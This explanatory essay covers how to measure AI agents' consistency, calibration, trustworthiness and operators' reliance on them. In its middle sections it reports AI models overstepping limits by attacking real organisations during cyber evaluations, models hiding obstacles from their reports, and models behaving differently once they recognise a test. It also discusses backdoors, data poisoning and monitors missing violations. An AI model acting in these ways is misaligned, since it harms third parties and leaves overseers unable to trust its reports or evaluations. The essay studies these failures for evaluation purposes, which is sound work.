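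Measuring outcome consistency over five runs makes an erratic agent look steadier than it is, because some tasks will come out the same every time by luck. Agent A's true score is 0.36, but it would average about 0.49 in samples of five runs. The metric also depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent with 12.9 percent accuracy scores 0.84 for outcome consistency, the same as agents with 68.5 and 79.2 percent accuracy. An agent that nearly always fails has little room to be inconsistent, so the lowest possible score is 0.55 at 12.9 percent accuracy, compared with 0.14 at 68.5 percent.

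The published scores are more reliable than those in the preprint. According to Princeton, the original formula gave a score of zero to every task whose runs did not all have the same result, and four readers pointed out the mistake. The researchers also found that agents could sometimes get GAIA's answers from a file on the test computer or from websites that host copies of the benchmark, and blocked access to both.

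The researchers acknowledge several limits. They used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and used another model to judge safety. Others could reasonably choose different metrics. Running the agents at a temperature of zero may have made them look more reliable than they are in ordinary use, and the tests included no deliberate attacks.

The scores also don't measure reliability in the usual engineering sense, which is the probability of working without failure, so a score of 0.89 doesn't mean that an agent works 89 percent of the time. Measuring that probability would require an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions, and the researchers argue that agents don't yet have any of these.

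As of late November 2026, the tracker had no model newer than Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May, so it can't show whether the latest models are more consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the Zero Energy cyber range, which is encouraging, but this is only one task. Even on that task, a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

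### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

One objection to testing reliability separately is that the tests may be wasted effort if accuracy keeps rising. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it reports 100 percent confidence in every answer.

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy. Current models are well short of that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. If one always fails on the same identifiable tasks, developers can investigate them and users can put safeguards around them, which they can't do if the failures change from run to run.

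Earlier work on image models partly supports both sides. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, 2023) compares more than 500 models that identified animal species, classified land use or detected cancer. Corso and his colleagues measured accuracy on familiar data, robustness to changed data, robustness to attack, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs. After allowing for the training methods, they found very little correlation between the five, so a developer who improves accuracy can't expect the others to improve too. But adapting a large pre-trained model to the task improved all five, as did combining several different models. Corso suggests that these methods may improve a model's underlying capability, which is roughly what we would expect if the objection is right.

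The objection is probably right that greater capability helps, but that isn't a reason to stop testing, because the remaining failures matter more as people hand over more work. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 claims a day with 99 percent accuracy, so it gets ten wrong. If the errors could be anywhere, someone has to check all 1,000 claims to catch them, but if they are always among the 50 claims in a foreign currency, checking those 50 is enough.

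How much this matters also depends on whether a person reviews the output before it is used. A coding assistant that succeeds 90 percent of the time and fails unpredictably can be useful, because a programmer reviews its suggestions. Rabanser and colleagues consider the same record unacceptable in an agent that acts alone. For some tasks, consistency isn't desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score very well on consistency but be of little use.

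### Declining to answer

A system with a reliable measure of its confidence can abstain when that confidence is low, either by declining to answer or by handing the task to someone else. The National Academies committee on safety-critical systems wants components that can do this case by case, with accuracy guaranteed to be high when uncertainty is low and other safeguards taking over when uncertainty is high.

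The best threshold depends on how much a right answer helps and how much a wrong one harms. Suppose a right answer saves an analyst one minute and a wrong one wastes nine. At confidence p, answering saves time on average only if p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × 9, so the system should answer only when p is above 90 percent. This rule works only if the system is well calibrated. If only half of the answers it gives with more than 90 percent confidence are right, the analyst will lose time by following the rule.

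A unit with enough analysts to check half of the answers only needs to rank them by confidence and send the lower half to the analysts. The ranking depends only on discrimination, so the confidence scores don't need to be calibrated.

Testers can show the benefit with an accuracy-coverage curve. They remove answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and plot the accuracy of the rest. The recogniser that reports 85 or 10 percent is 25 percent accurate when it answers every case and 85 percent accurate when it answers only the 20 confident ones. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the curve stays flat.

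The curves that Rabanser and colleagues drew for agents mostly show little benefit from abstaining. On GAIA, this could raise most models' accuracy modestly. On τ-bench, most curves looked no better than dropping answers at random, and only those for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were somewhat better. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's discrimination score of 0.72 on the same benchmark. But with 26 tasks and an accuracy near 80 percent, GPT-5.5 failed the equivalent of only about five tasks, so both results rest on little data.

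These agents also rated their confidence after finishing the task. The researchers chose this method because customers can't see inside commercial models and can usually only ask the model. A rating given afterward can help a person decide which finished work to check. But an agent that has already paid a refund can no longer abstain, so an agent that takes irreversible actions needs a useful confidence estimate before it acts, which the study didn't measure.

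### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Low confidence is an unreliable way to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. A typical image classifier divides 100 percent of its confidence among the categories it was trained on. Suppose it was trained only on launchers and lorries, and is then given an image of a combine harvester. The two figures still have to add up to 100 percent, so if the harvester shares a few features with a launcher, the classifier may report a launcher with 95 percent confidence.

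Developers can add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. A simple version works like this:

1. The model converts each training image into a list of numbers that describe its features, and the detector stores the lists.
2. When a new image arrives, the model converts it in the same way, and the detector measures the distance to the nearest stored lists.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the image or alerts an operator.

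Developers might set the threshold so that the detector rejects 1 percent of familiar images. A lower threshold rejects more unfamiliar images but also more familiar ones.

The detector can fail because it depends on the features that the model learned. If every training image came from one sensor at one angle, the model may not have learned features that distinguish sensors or angles. An overhead image might then produce feature values close to those of familiar images, and the detector would let it through. According to the National Academies committee, detection of unfamiliar inputs is valid only if the training data varied in all the important ways in which new data will differ, and nobody can check that assumption before the system enters service.

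An unfamiliar image may be easy to recognise, such as a launcher in an unusual colour, and a familiar one may be very hard, such as a distant launcher in haze. A system therefore needs both the novelty detector and a good confidence figure. The committee also wants an "outer loop", in which people study the novelties the system detects, collect more data on them and retrain the system.

### DARPA's programme on machine competence

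The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent several years trying to build systems that could report on their own competence. When DARPA (2019) announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme (CAML), it said that autonomous systems couldn't warn their human partners in real time when weather or lighting affected their performance. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* describes a plan for three years of research followed by one year of demonstrations.

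The programme manager, Jiangying Zhou, illustrated the aim with two self-driving cars in an announcement reprinted in full in Space War's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019). A passenger wants to travel at night in the rain. One car reports that it can tell a person from an object with 90 percent accuracy in those conditions and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99 percent accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts.

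Zhou left the choice to the passenger, but statistics can help. If the first car was right 900 times out of 1,000 and the second 98 times out of 99, the first car's true accuracy is probably between 88 and 92 percent and the second's is probably above 94 percent. The second car is the better choice despite its shorter record, at least if both met similar people and objects. If the second car had been right 10 times out of 10, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 69 percent, and its short record would be a good reason for doubt. A competence report therefore has to include the number of cases along with the score.

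*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) summarises the four metrics CAML used to judge systems' reports of their own competence. Coverage measures whether the system has identified everything that affects its competence, and correctness measures whether it has correctly identified the effect of each influence. Fidelity measures how accurately the system predicts its level of competence, and reliability measures whether it maintains the level it states.

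*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (2022) reports one team's second-year results. The team's system identified more than 95 percent of the conditions that controlled a machine-learning agent's competence. It correctly predicted the agent's strategy in 90 percent of trials, or 100 percent when it could predict a range of likely strategies instead of a single one. Fidelity was 80 percent, but only for a high-level summary over a few combinations of conditions.

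These are the developers' own figures, and the lowest is for the ability an operator needs most. The team also counted the system as correct when it predicted what the agent would do, so a correct prediction that a drone will turn left doesn't show whether turning left will work.

The team's system could suggest an alternative when it predicted that an image-recognition network was more than 99 percent likely to fail. If that was the actual threshold, the system would have kept using a network that was 95 percent likely to fail, which seems far too risky for most military tasks.

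CAML also produced MindfuL, software that BAE Systems developed with MIT. Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software* describes it as, in effect, an audit of a machine-learning system. BAE said the first release could detect when a system entered an environment it had not been trained for. The Air Force analysts lacked this kind of warning. DARPA's *Competency Aware Machine Learning* page now lists the programme as complete.

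A system's report of its own competence can be wrong for the same reasons as the system itself. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* distinguishes an agent's perceived competence from its actual competence, and notes that agents often assess themselves using data from their own model of the task. If a drone's model of flight leaves out crosswinds, the drone can succeed at all 1,000 simulated landings and report high confidence before landing in a gale. Testers can catch this error only by comparing the drone's reports with real landings in a range of winds, including some the developers did not choose.

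## Trustworthiness: whether the system avoids doing what it should not

A drone could land safely in any wind, report its own limits accurately and still do something its commander has forbidden. Suppose an air force is choosing between two attack drones, A and B. They find the same share of targets, lose the same amount of accuracy in fog and withstand the same jamming. If a commander sends a recall order, drone A turns back wherever it is. Drone B does too, unless it is within two kilometres of its target, when it carries on and attacks. The drones have identical scores because none of the tests included a recall order.

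The buyer cannot use any measure of competence or robustness from those tests to choose between the drones, but drone A is plainly better. A commander may send a recall after learning that the target is a hospital or that a ceasefire has begun, and the last two kilometres are the last chance to stop the attack.

Drone B could behave like this without anyone having designed it to. If its developers rewarded hits and practised recalls only soon after launch, the rules "always turn back" and "turn back unless the target is close" would fit the training equally well, and the learning algorithm could have learned either.

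It is reasonable to count obeying recalls as part of the job, and to say that drone B is incompetent and the testers described the task badly. The testers could easily add a recall, but they would also have to check that the drone doesn't attack people who are surrendering, broadcast its position or fly home with a live warhead, and they could keep adding to this list indefinitely. A buyer can describe what a drone is for in a sentence or two, but testers have to imagine what else it might do before they can test for it.

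Even a test with recalls could miss the fault. Suppose each test flight covers 100 kilometres and the tester sends a recall at a random point. Each recall has a 2 percent chance of falling in the last two kilometres, so ten flights have an 18 percent chance of exposing drone B, and it takes 149 flights to raise that chance to 95 percent. A tester who considered when a recall matters most would send it in those last two kilometres and find the fault on the first flight.

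### A dogfight without the training rules

The scoring in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, held in August 2020, left out a safety rule. AI agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against each other in close combat with guns. The winning agent, built by Heron Systems, then won all five rounds against an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot. The agent relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which Air Force rules forbid in training because the two aircraft can easily collide.

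The agent disobeyed no one, since the contest rewarded shooting down the opponent, and a simulated collision hurts nobody. The agent also received exact information about its opponent's position, which a pilot in a real cockpit would not have. The five wins are therefore good evidence of skill in that simulator, but they don't show whether the agent would keep a safe distance from a human training partner. In a war, a commander might want the head-on attack. Testers can't label a manoeuvre as unwanted until they know where the system will use it and what its users have ruled out.

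### Whether a machine can be trustworthy at all

Some philosophers would object to calling even drone A trustworthy. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To be trustworthy, someone must have the right motives or commitments towards the people who depend on them.
2. Machines have no motives or commitments.
3. So machines cannot be trustworthy, and people can only rely on them.

The philosopher Annette Baier supported the distinction by pointing out that trust can end in betrayal, while mere reliance can only end in disappointment. A person can reasonably resent a friend who promises to hold a ladder and wanders off, but has no reason to resent a shelf that collapses. Karen Jones, another philosopher, holds that a trustworthy person must be competent and must also respond to the fact that somebody is counting on them.

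The usual objection to the first premise, that trustworthiness requires motives, is that people call courts and postal services trustworthy because they follow their rules, regardless of how their staff feel about them. The premise may also be true only of people. A definition of trustworthy surgeons has to mention motives because even a brilliant surgeon can decide not to turn up, but a machine makes no such decision. Requiring motives of machines as well builds the conclusion into the definition.

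That is a good objection, but drone B complicates it. Drone B turns back at ten kilometres but not at one kilometre, where it is just as able to. So a machine without motives can still fail the people who depend on it, much as the absent surgeon does. In place of a person's commitment, the machine needs a tendency to respect limits that persists in situations nobody tested.

Saying that machines inherit their designers' good intentions does little to answer the second premise, since drone B's designers may have meant well too. A better reply is that some language models learn written principles in training, apply them to new cases and refuse instructions that conflict with them, which at least functions like a commitment. A defender of the argument can answer that the model has nothing at stake and cannot take responsibility. No test is likely to settle that dispute, but testers can find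 out how reliably a model follows its principles.

If "trustworthy" means deserving reliance, the argument is only a weak objection, because on its own terms people can rely on machines and some machines deserve it more than others. But it is right about responsibility. Nobody can hold drone B to account for a strike after a recall, so the blame has to fall on the people who built, approved or sent it.

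Heather Roff and David Danks apply a similar distinction to autonomous weapons in a 2018 paper, "Trust but Verify". According to *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, another of the British training cards produced with Dstl, they separate trust based on predictability from interpersonal trust, which involves understanding a system's values, beliefs and dispositions. Predictability is enough for a simple tool that follows fixed rules. A weapon that adapts to a changing battlefield is harder to predict, so its operators need interpersonal trust. Roff and Danks think military buying, training and deployment do little to develop it. They recommend training operators in how the weapon makes decisions, designing it to be understandable, and evaluating it throughout its service.

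The idea is useful, although the word "interpersonal" doesn't suit a missile. Thousands of successful flights without a recall would make drone B look perfectly predictable, but an operator who knew that its developers had rewarded only hits would have a reason to ask about recalls.

### Keeping control of a system nobody can vouch for

In *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword*, Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019) distinguish trust from reliance by control rather than motive. To trust a system, in their terms, is to delegate a task with little or no control over how the system does it, whereas to rely on it is to delegate the task but keep some control, above all the power to stop the system. They treat trustworthiness as a combination of the probability that a system will behave as expected, judged from its past behaviour, and the risk to its user if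 it does not.

They argue that nobody can estimate that probability for an AI that defends a computer network. Attackers may have corrupted its training data or planted a backdoor, a hidden association that changes the system's output only when a particular trigger appears. Until then the system behaves normally, so a spotless record doesn't prove that it is sound. Taddeo and colleagues cite a study of a system that set drug doses, in which adding 8 percent false data changed the doses of half the patients by about 75 percent.

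They don't conclude that organisations should stop using AI for this work. They want standards to drop the aim of encouraging trust and to require three kinds of control:

- Suppliers develop the model in-house, and collect and store its data themselves.
- They train it against simulated attacks of a specified sophistication.
- They monitor it constantly by comparing it with a clone that runs in controlled conditions, and raise an alert when the two diverge.

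The paper acknowledges that this may cost too much for ordinary businesses, but says national security and defence users should meet all of it. The in-house requirement has become harder to meet since 2019, because few organisations could now train a leading general-purpose model themselves. The clone should help detect tampering that affects only the deployed system, but it is less useful against a fault that both copies share. Drone B and its clone would behave identically, and testers would find nothing wrong unless they sent the clone a late recall.

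The case for reliance with oversight is strong wherever somebody has time to intervene, but it depends on the controls working. A commander who supervises drone B cannot control it in the last two kilometres, however closely they watch. Oversight can make up for many doubts about a system, but people first need good evidence that the system will stop when ordered to.

### Counting violations and weighing them

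To measure unwanted behaviour, testers usually write rules, such as "do not delete data without permission", and count the tasks in which the system breaks one. They then grade each violation by the harm it did or could have done, as the Princeton researchers did with their agents.

AI companies publish similar counts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested for unintended outcomes, such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely, and found that GPT-6 Astra produced them 89 percent less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

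Both results are encouraging, but they are relative. A fall of 89 percent could be from 9 tasks in 100 to 1 in 100, or from 9 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, and a buyer would want to know which. A flag count also depends on how many violations the reviewer or monitor catches. If two models each commit 100 violations, and a monitor catches 80 of the first model's and 40 of the second's, the second gets half as many flags for the same conduct. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it says this finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection. The finding is a reason to check a sample of the unflagged tasks by hand, though it doesn't show that the monitor missed more violations in the coding simulation.

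Counts also need weights, because some violations are much worse than others. A simple way to combine the two is:

risk per mission = probability of a violation × expected severity of a violation

Suppose commanders send a recall on one mission in 100, and one recall in ten arrives when the drone is within two kilometres of its target. Drone B would therefore ignore a recall on one mission in 1,000. A third drone, C, obeys every recall but strays from its assigned route on 5 percent of missions, forcing other aircraft to go around it. The air force rates the severity of straying at 1 and of attacking after a recall at 1,000.

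| | Drone B | Drone C |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Attacks after a late recall | Strays from its route |
| Violations per 1,000 missions | 1 | 50 |
| Severity of each | 1,000 | 1 |
| Risk per mission | 1 | 0.05 |

Drone C breaks the rules 50 times as often as drone B, but drone B carries 20 times the risk if attacking after a recall is 1,000 times as bad as straying. The figure of 1,000 is a guess, but drone B is the riskier one as long as the figure is above 50, and most commanders could judge whether it is without a calculation.

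The choice of scale can reverse the result. Many organisations grade severity from 1 to 5. If straying gets a 1 and the attack gets a 5, drone B's risk comes to 0.005 and drone C's to 0.05, which makes drone C look ten times worse. These grades only rank harms, but multiplying them by probabilities treats the worst outcome as five times as bad as the mildest.

Expected severity is an average, and a few bad cases can dominate it. If one in 100 of drone C's detours ended in a collision with a severity of 500, the expected severity of a detour would rise from 1 to about 6, and collisions would account for more than four fifths of that 6. A separate limit on the worst outcomes therefore makes sense.

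Rare violations are hard to find by flying ordinary missions. In 300 realistic test missions, drone C would stray about 15 times, while drone B would have a 74 percent chance of doing nothing wrong, so drone B would probably get the better report even though it is more dangerous. Testers can find rare violations much more efficiently by creating the dangerous situation on purpose. If they sent 20 late recalls, drone B would ignore all 20. They could then multiply that failure rate by an estimate of how often late recalls happen in service.

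### Seven runs on the real internet

Anthropic measures its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of secret information. In several of these exercises in 2026, the models were told they had no internet access, but an outside partner's configuration error had left them connected. The models attacked real organisations, which exposed a gap in testing. As is normal in such tests, they were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

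The company disclosed three incidents in July, and in September Anthropic published an assessment of them that also disclosed a fourth. The four incidents cover seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of activity.

| Model | What it did | How it described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Simulated |
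| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped | A replica of the internet, and later real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

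Anthropic's first report of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated them as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Anthropic has since changed its mind, and says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their own statements.

Anthropic reached its new view by reading the models' actions and written reasoning more thoroughly, analysing activity inside the models, and rerunning them from chosen points in the records with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer in these reruns that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of the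 model without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. It calls the other fault recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. The faults varied between models. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised that the company was real and assumed that it was a permitted target, but it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised an attack. The internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that its surroundings were real, but it went on attacking in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

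Some facts count in the models' favour. Their instructions contained a false statement about the internet and did not say which systems were off limits, so in Tate's terms nobody was using the models correctly. Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the exercise, and some runs included attempts to stop the task. But a soldier on an exercise who starts to see real civilians is supposed to stop and ask, whatever the briefing said. Anthropic likewise holds that its models should behave properly even when other protections fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test in which AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a configuration error, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

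How common these incidents are depends on which tests are counted. Anthropic's original search covered about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which the company thought a model could have reached the internet. It found six of the seven runs, or about one in 23,500. Most of those tests presumably gave the model little reason to attack an outsider. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with no solution inside the permitted area, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30 percent of the time. The rates from the simulated exercise are more informative for anyone planning to use these models for hacking exercises than the rate from the search.

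Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. None had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. The company has now added such a test and expects that other gaps remain.

According to Anthropic's analysis, two safeguards missing from the exercises would have helped in the three incidents it studied in depth. The filters on its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. A monitor that reviews models' written reasoning afterwards would have caught two but missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. Nearly all of this is Anthropic's judgement of its own products. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently, with wide access to records and staff.

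### Work that looks finished

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

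Failing to report an obstacle can be serious, even if it sounds minor compared with a break-in. Suppose an agent has to check 12 months of accounts, can't open the file for March, and reports that the accounts are in order. It hasn't broken into or deleted anything, but its manager now wrongly believes that all 12 months were checked and has no reason to look at March. If the agent had reported the problem, it would have caused only a few minutes' delay. Counting only improper actions would therefore give too favourable a picture of the new models.

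OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses these omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception". That term is stronger than "omission", since a missing line in a report doesn't prove an intention to deceive, but the manager is misled either way. OpenAI has added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce the omissions. Customers who use the model through other software may not have those instructions, so they should run the test on their own set-up.

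The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks the similar alignment scores mean developers are falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time and the challenge to grow. This is a prediction, but it is supported by OpenAI's own finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested.

### When a model recognises the test

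A safety test is useful only if the system behaves in the test as it will in use. If a model can tell the two apart, the test measures only how it behaves when it detects a test. A system can do this without having a mind or a plan. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software that turned on the full pollution controls when it recognised an emissions test, so the diesel cars that ran it passed in the laboratory but polluted on the road.

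Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.1 percent of the tasks it takes for tests and 5 percent of the tasks it takes for real. If it recognises 90 percent of tests and mistakes 10 percent of real tasks for tests, then:

- violation rate in testing = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59 percent
- violation rate in use = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.51 percent

The real rate is more than seven times the measured one. If a later version recognises 99 percent of tests and is otherwise unchanged, its measured rate falls to about 0.15 percent, a fourfold improvement in the score with no change in how the model behaves in use. By the same reasoning, a new model that matches its predecessor's score while recognising more tests may behave worse in use. Recognising tests does not distort the score if the model behaves the same way in tests and in use.

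Experiments suggest that models often behave better when they know they are being tested. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, describes such experiments in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). Covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed models' awareness of being in a test and fell when they added it. According to *Transformer*, Apollo judged that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, given how often it recognised tests.

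Test awareness can also make a model behave worse. Abdelnabi and Salem's *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* compares it to the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to change their behaviour when someone is studying them, and notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it sees no real consequences. A similar problem complicates Anthropic's replications, in which the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The 30 percent figure could therefore overstate what these models would do to a real company, or it could reflect the same biased reasoning that preceded the real attacks.

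*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), the most direct comparison of tests with real use, examined how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Here too, all six did worse in the tests, which were OpenAI's safety tests, than in comparable decisions in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, raising it if the stated purpose was correct and lowering it if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose.

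This may explain why the other findings differ in direction. A model that thinks an obstacle is a test of persistence may push past a warning it would otherwise respect, and one that recognises a test of honesty will probably behave more honestly than usual. If so, a tester can't correct for test awareness by always adjusting scores in the same direction. Hsu and Arnesen's result also depends on how well they matched the real decisions to the tests, since the real ones may have been easier.

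Testers also cannot easily count how often a model recognises a test. They usually look for remarks about testing in its written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Transformer reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra can solve, without visible reasoning, mathematics problems that take a human expert about half an hour. Noticing that a company's files look invented is surely easier, so a model may be able to do that without visible reasoning too.

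*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* reviews three remedies: making tests resemble real use more closely, limiting what models learn about testing during training, and suppressing the awareness itself. For the third, Abdelnabi and Salem found the activity inside models that accompanies test awareness and used it to steer them towards or away from that state. This requires access to a model's internal workings, which buyers of commercial models rarely have. Steering also slightly alters the model, so the results can supplement, but not replace, tests of the version customers will use.

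Developers can also observe real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits in which testers try to provoke misbehaviour. Monitoring real use largely avoids the problem of artificial tests, but by then the model can do real harm. An office agent handles thousands of small tasks, so its developers can catch a bad habit early. An attack drone may fly only exercises in peacetime, so its first late recall outside an exercise could come in a war.

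## Human reliance: whether operators trust the system the right amount

A system can be competent, robust and well behaved and still fail because of how people use it. Tate's third condition for trustworthiness is that the intended users dependably use the system correctly, and designers can easily misjudge whether they will. When Boeing assessed the hazards of MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 Max, it assumed that pilots would react in a particular way if the software activated by mistake. The software caused complications on three flights in 2018 and 2019, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. US investigators found that the pilots reacted differently on each flight, and not as Boeing had assumed, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from the Georgetown research centre CSET.

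### Relying too much, too little or about right

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what a person does. An operator may distrust a system and follow it anyway because there is no time to do anything else.

Operators rely on a system appropriately when they accept its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Over-reliance is accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance is rejecting correct ones. Psychologists call the tendency to over-rely on machines automation bias. It leads people to follow bad advice or fail to act on a problem because no alarm has sounded. The opposite tendency, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence for it, is called algorithm aversion.

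Suppose a recogniser gives an operator 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 810 (appropriate) | 90 (under-reliance) | 900 |
| System wrong | 40 (over-reliance) | 60 (appropriate) | 100 |

- Over-reliance rate = 40 / 100 = 40 percent of wrong recommendations
- Under-reliance rate = 90 / 900 = 10 percent of right recommendations
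- Appropriate reliance = (810 + 60) / 1,000 = 87 percent of all recommendations

The last figure is a poor summary. An operator who accepted every answer without checking would score 90 percent, three points higher than this one, but would let through all 100 mistakes instead of 40. If rejecting a right answer only leads to a second look and accepting a wrong one leads to deaths, the operator who checks is far better.

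The labels also depend on hindsight. An operator who follows a system that is right 99 percent of the time, and sees no sign of trouble, has acted sensibly even if the answer turns out to be wrong. The fairest cases for measuring over-reliance are therefore those where the operator had enough information to spot the mistake.

### How a better system can make a worse team

Suppose an air force replaces a recogniser that is right 90 percent of the time with one that is right 95 percent. An analyst who checks the answers catches four in five mistakes and never overturns a right answer. The old recogniser made enough mistakes to keep the analyst alert, but the new one is right so often that the analyst mostly stops checking.

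| Per 1,000 answers | Old recogniser | New recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by the recogniser | 100 | 50 |
| Share of answers the analyst checks | 90% | 20% |
| Mistakes the analyst catches | 72 | 8 |
| Mistakes that remain | 28 | 42 |

The new recogniser makes half as many mistakes as the old one, but the analyst and recogniser together make 50 percent more. They would make fewer than before only if the analyst checked more than 55 percent of the new recogniser's answers. The analyst saves 700 checks, which may be worth 14 extra mistakes if they do little harm, but not if each one is a strike on the wrong vehicle.

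The numbers are invented, but the effect has been observed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A tester who measures only the model would report the new recogniser as an improvement.

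### An experiment in nine countries

To measure reliance, researchers need to know what a person would have answered without the machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked participants for that answer first. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail.

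After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

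People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of changing was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. On this view, complete novices distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

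The curve shows who follows AI advice, but not whether the advice was good. The main measure counts a change from a wrong answer to a right one, which is appropriate reliance, the same as a change from right to wrong. The expert end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. The average practice score was 53 percent on a task with two possible answers, so many participants were close to guessing, and it was reasonable for them to take advice.

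Asking people for a first answer may also make them stick to it. An analyst who sees the AI's label from the start never commits to an answer beforehand, so experiments of this kind could understate over-reliance in real use.

### Cadets and officers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured over-reliance only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice.

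Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages understate over-reliance because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and experience with it.

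The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice. The paper suggests that military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but says it cannot prove it. The study had no group of cadets without the training, and the public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets also scored 77 percent during practice, against 52 percent for the public. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but a score out of five is a rough measure of skill.

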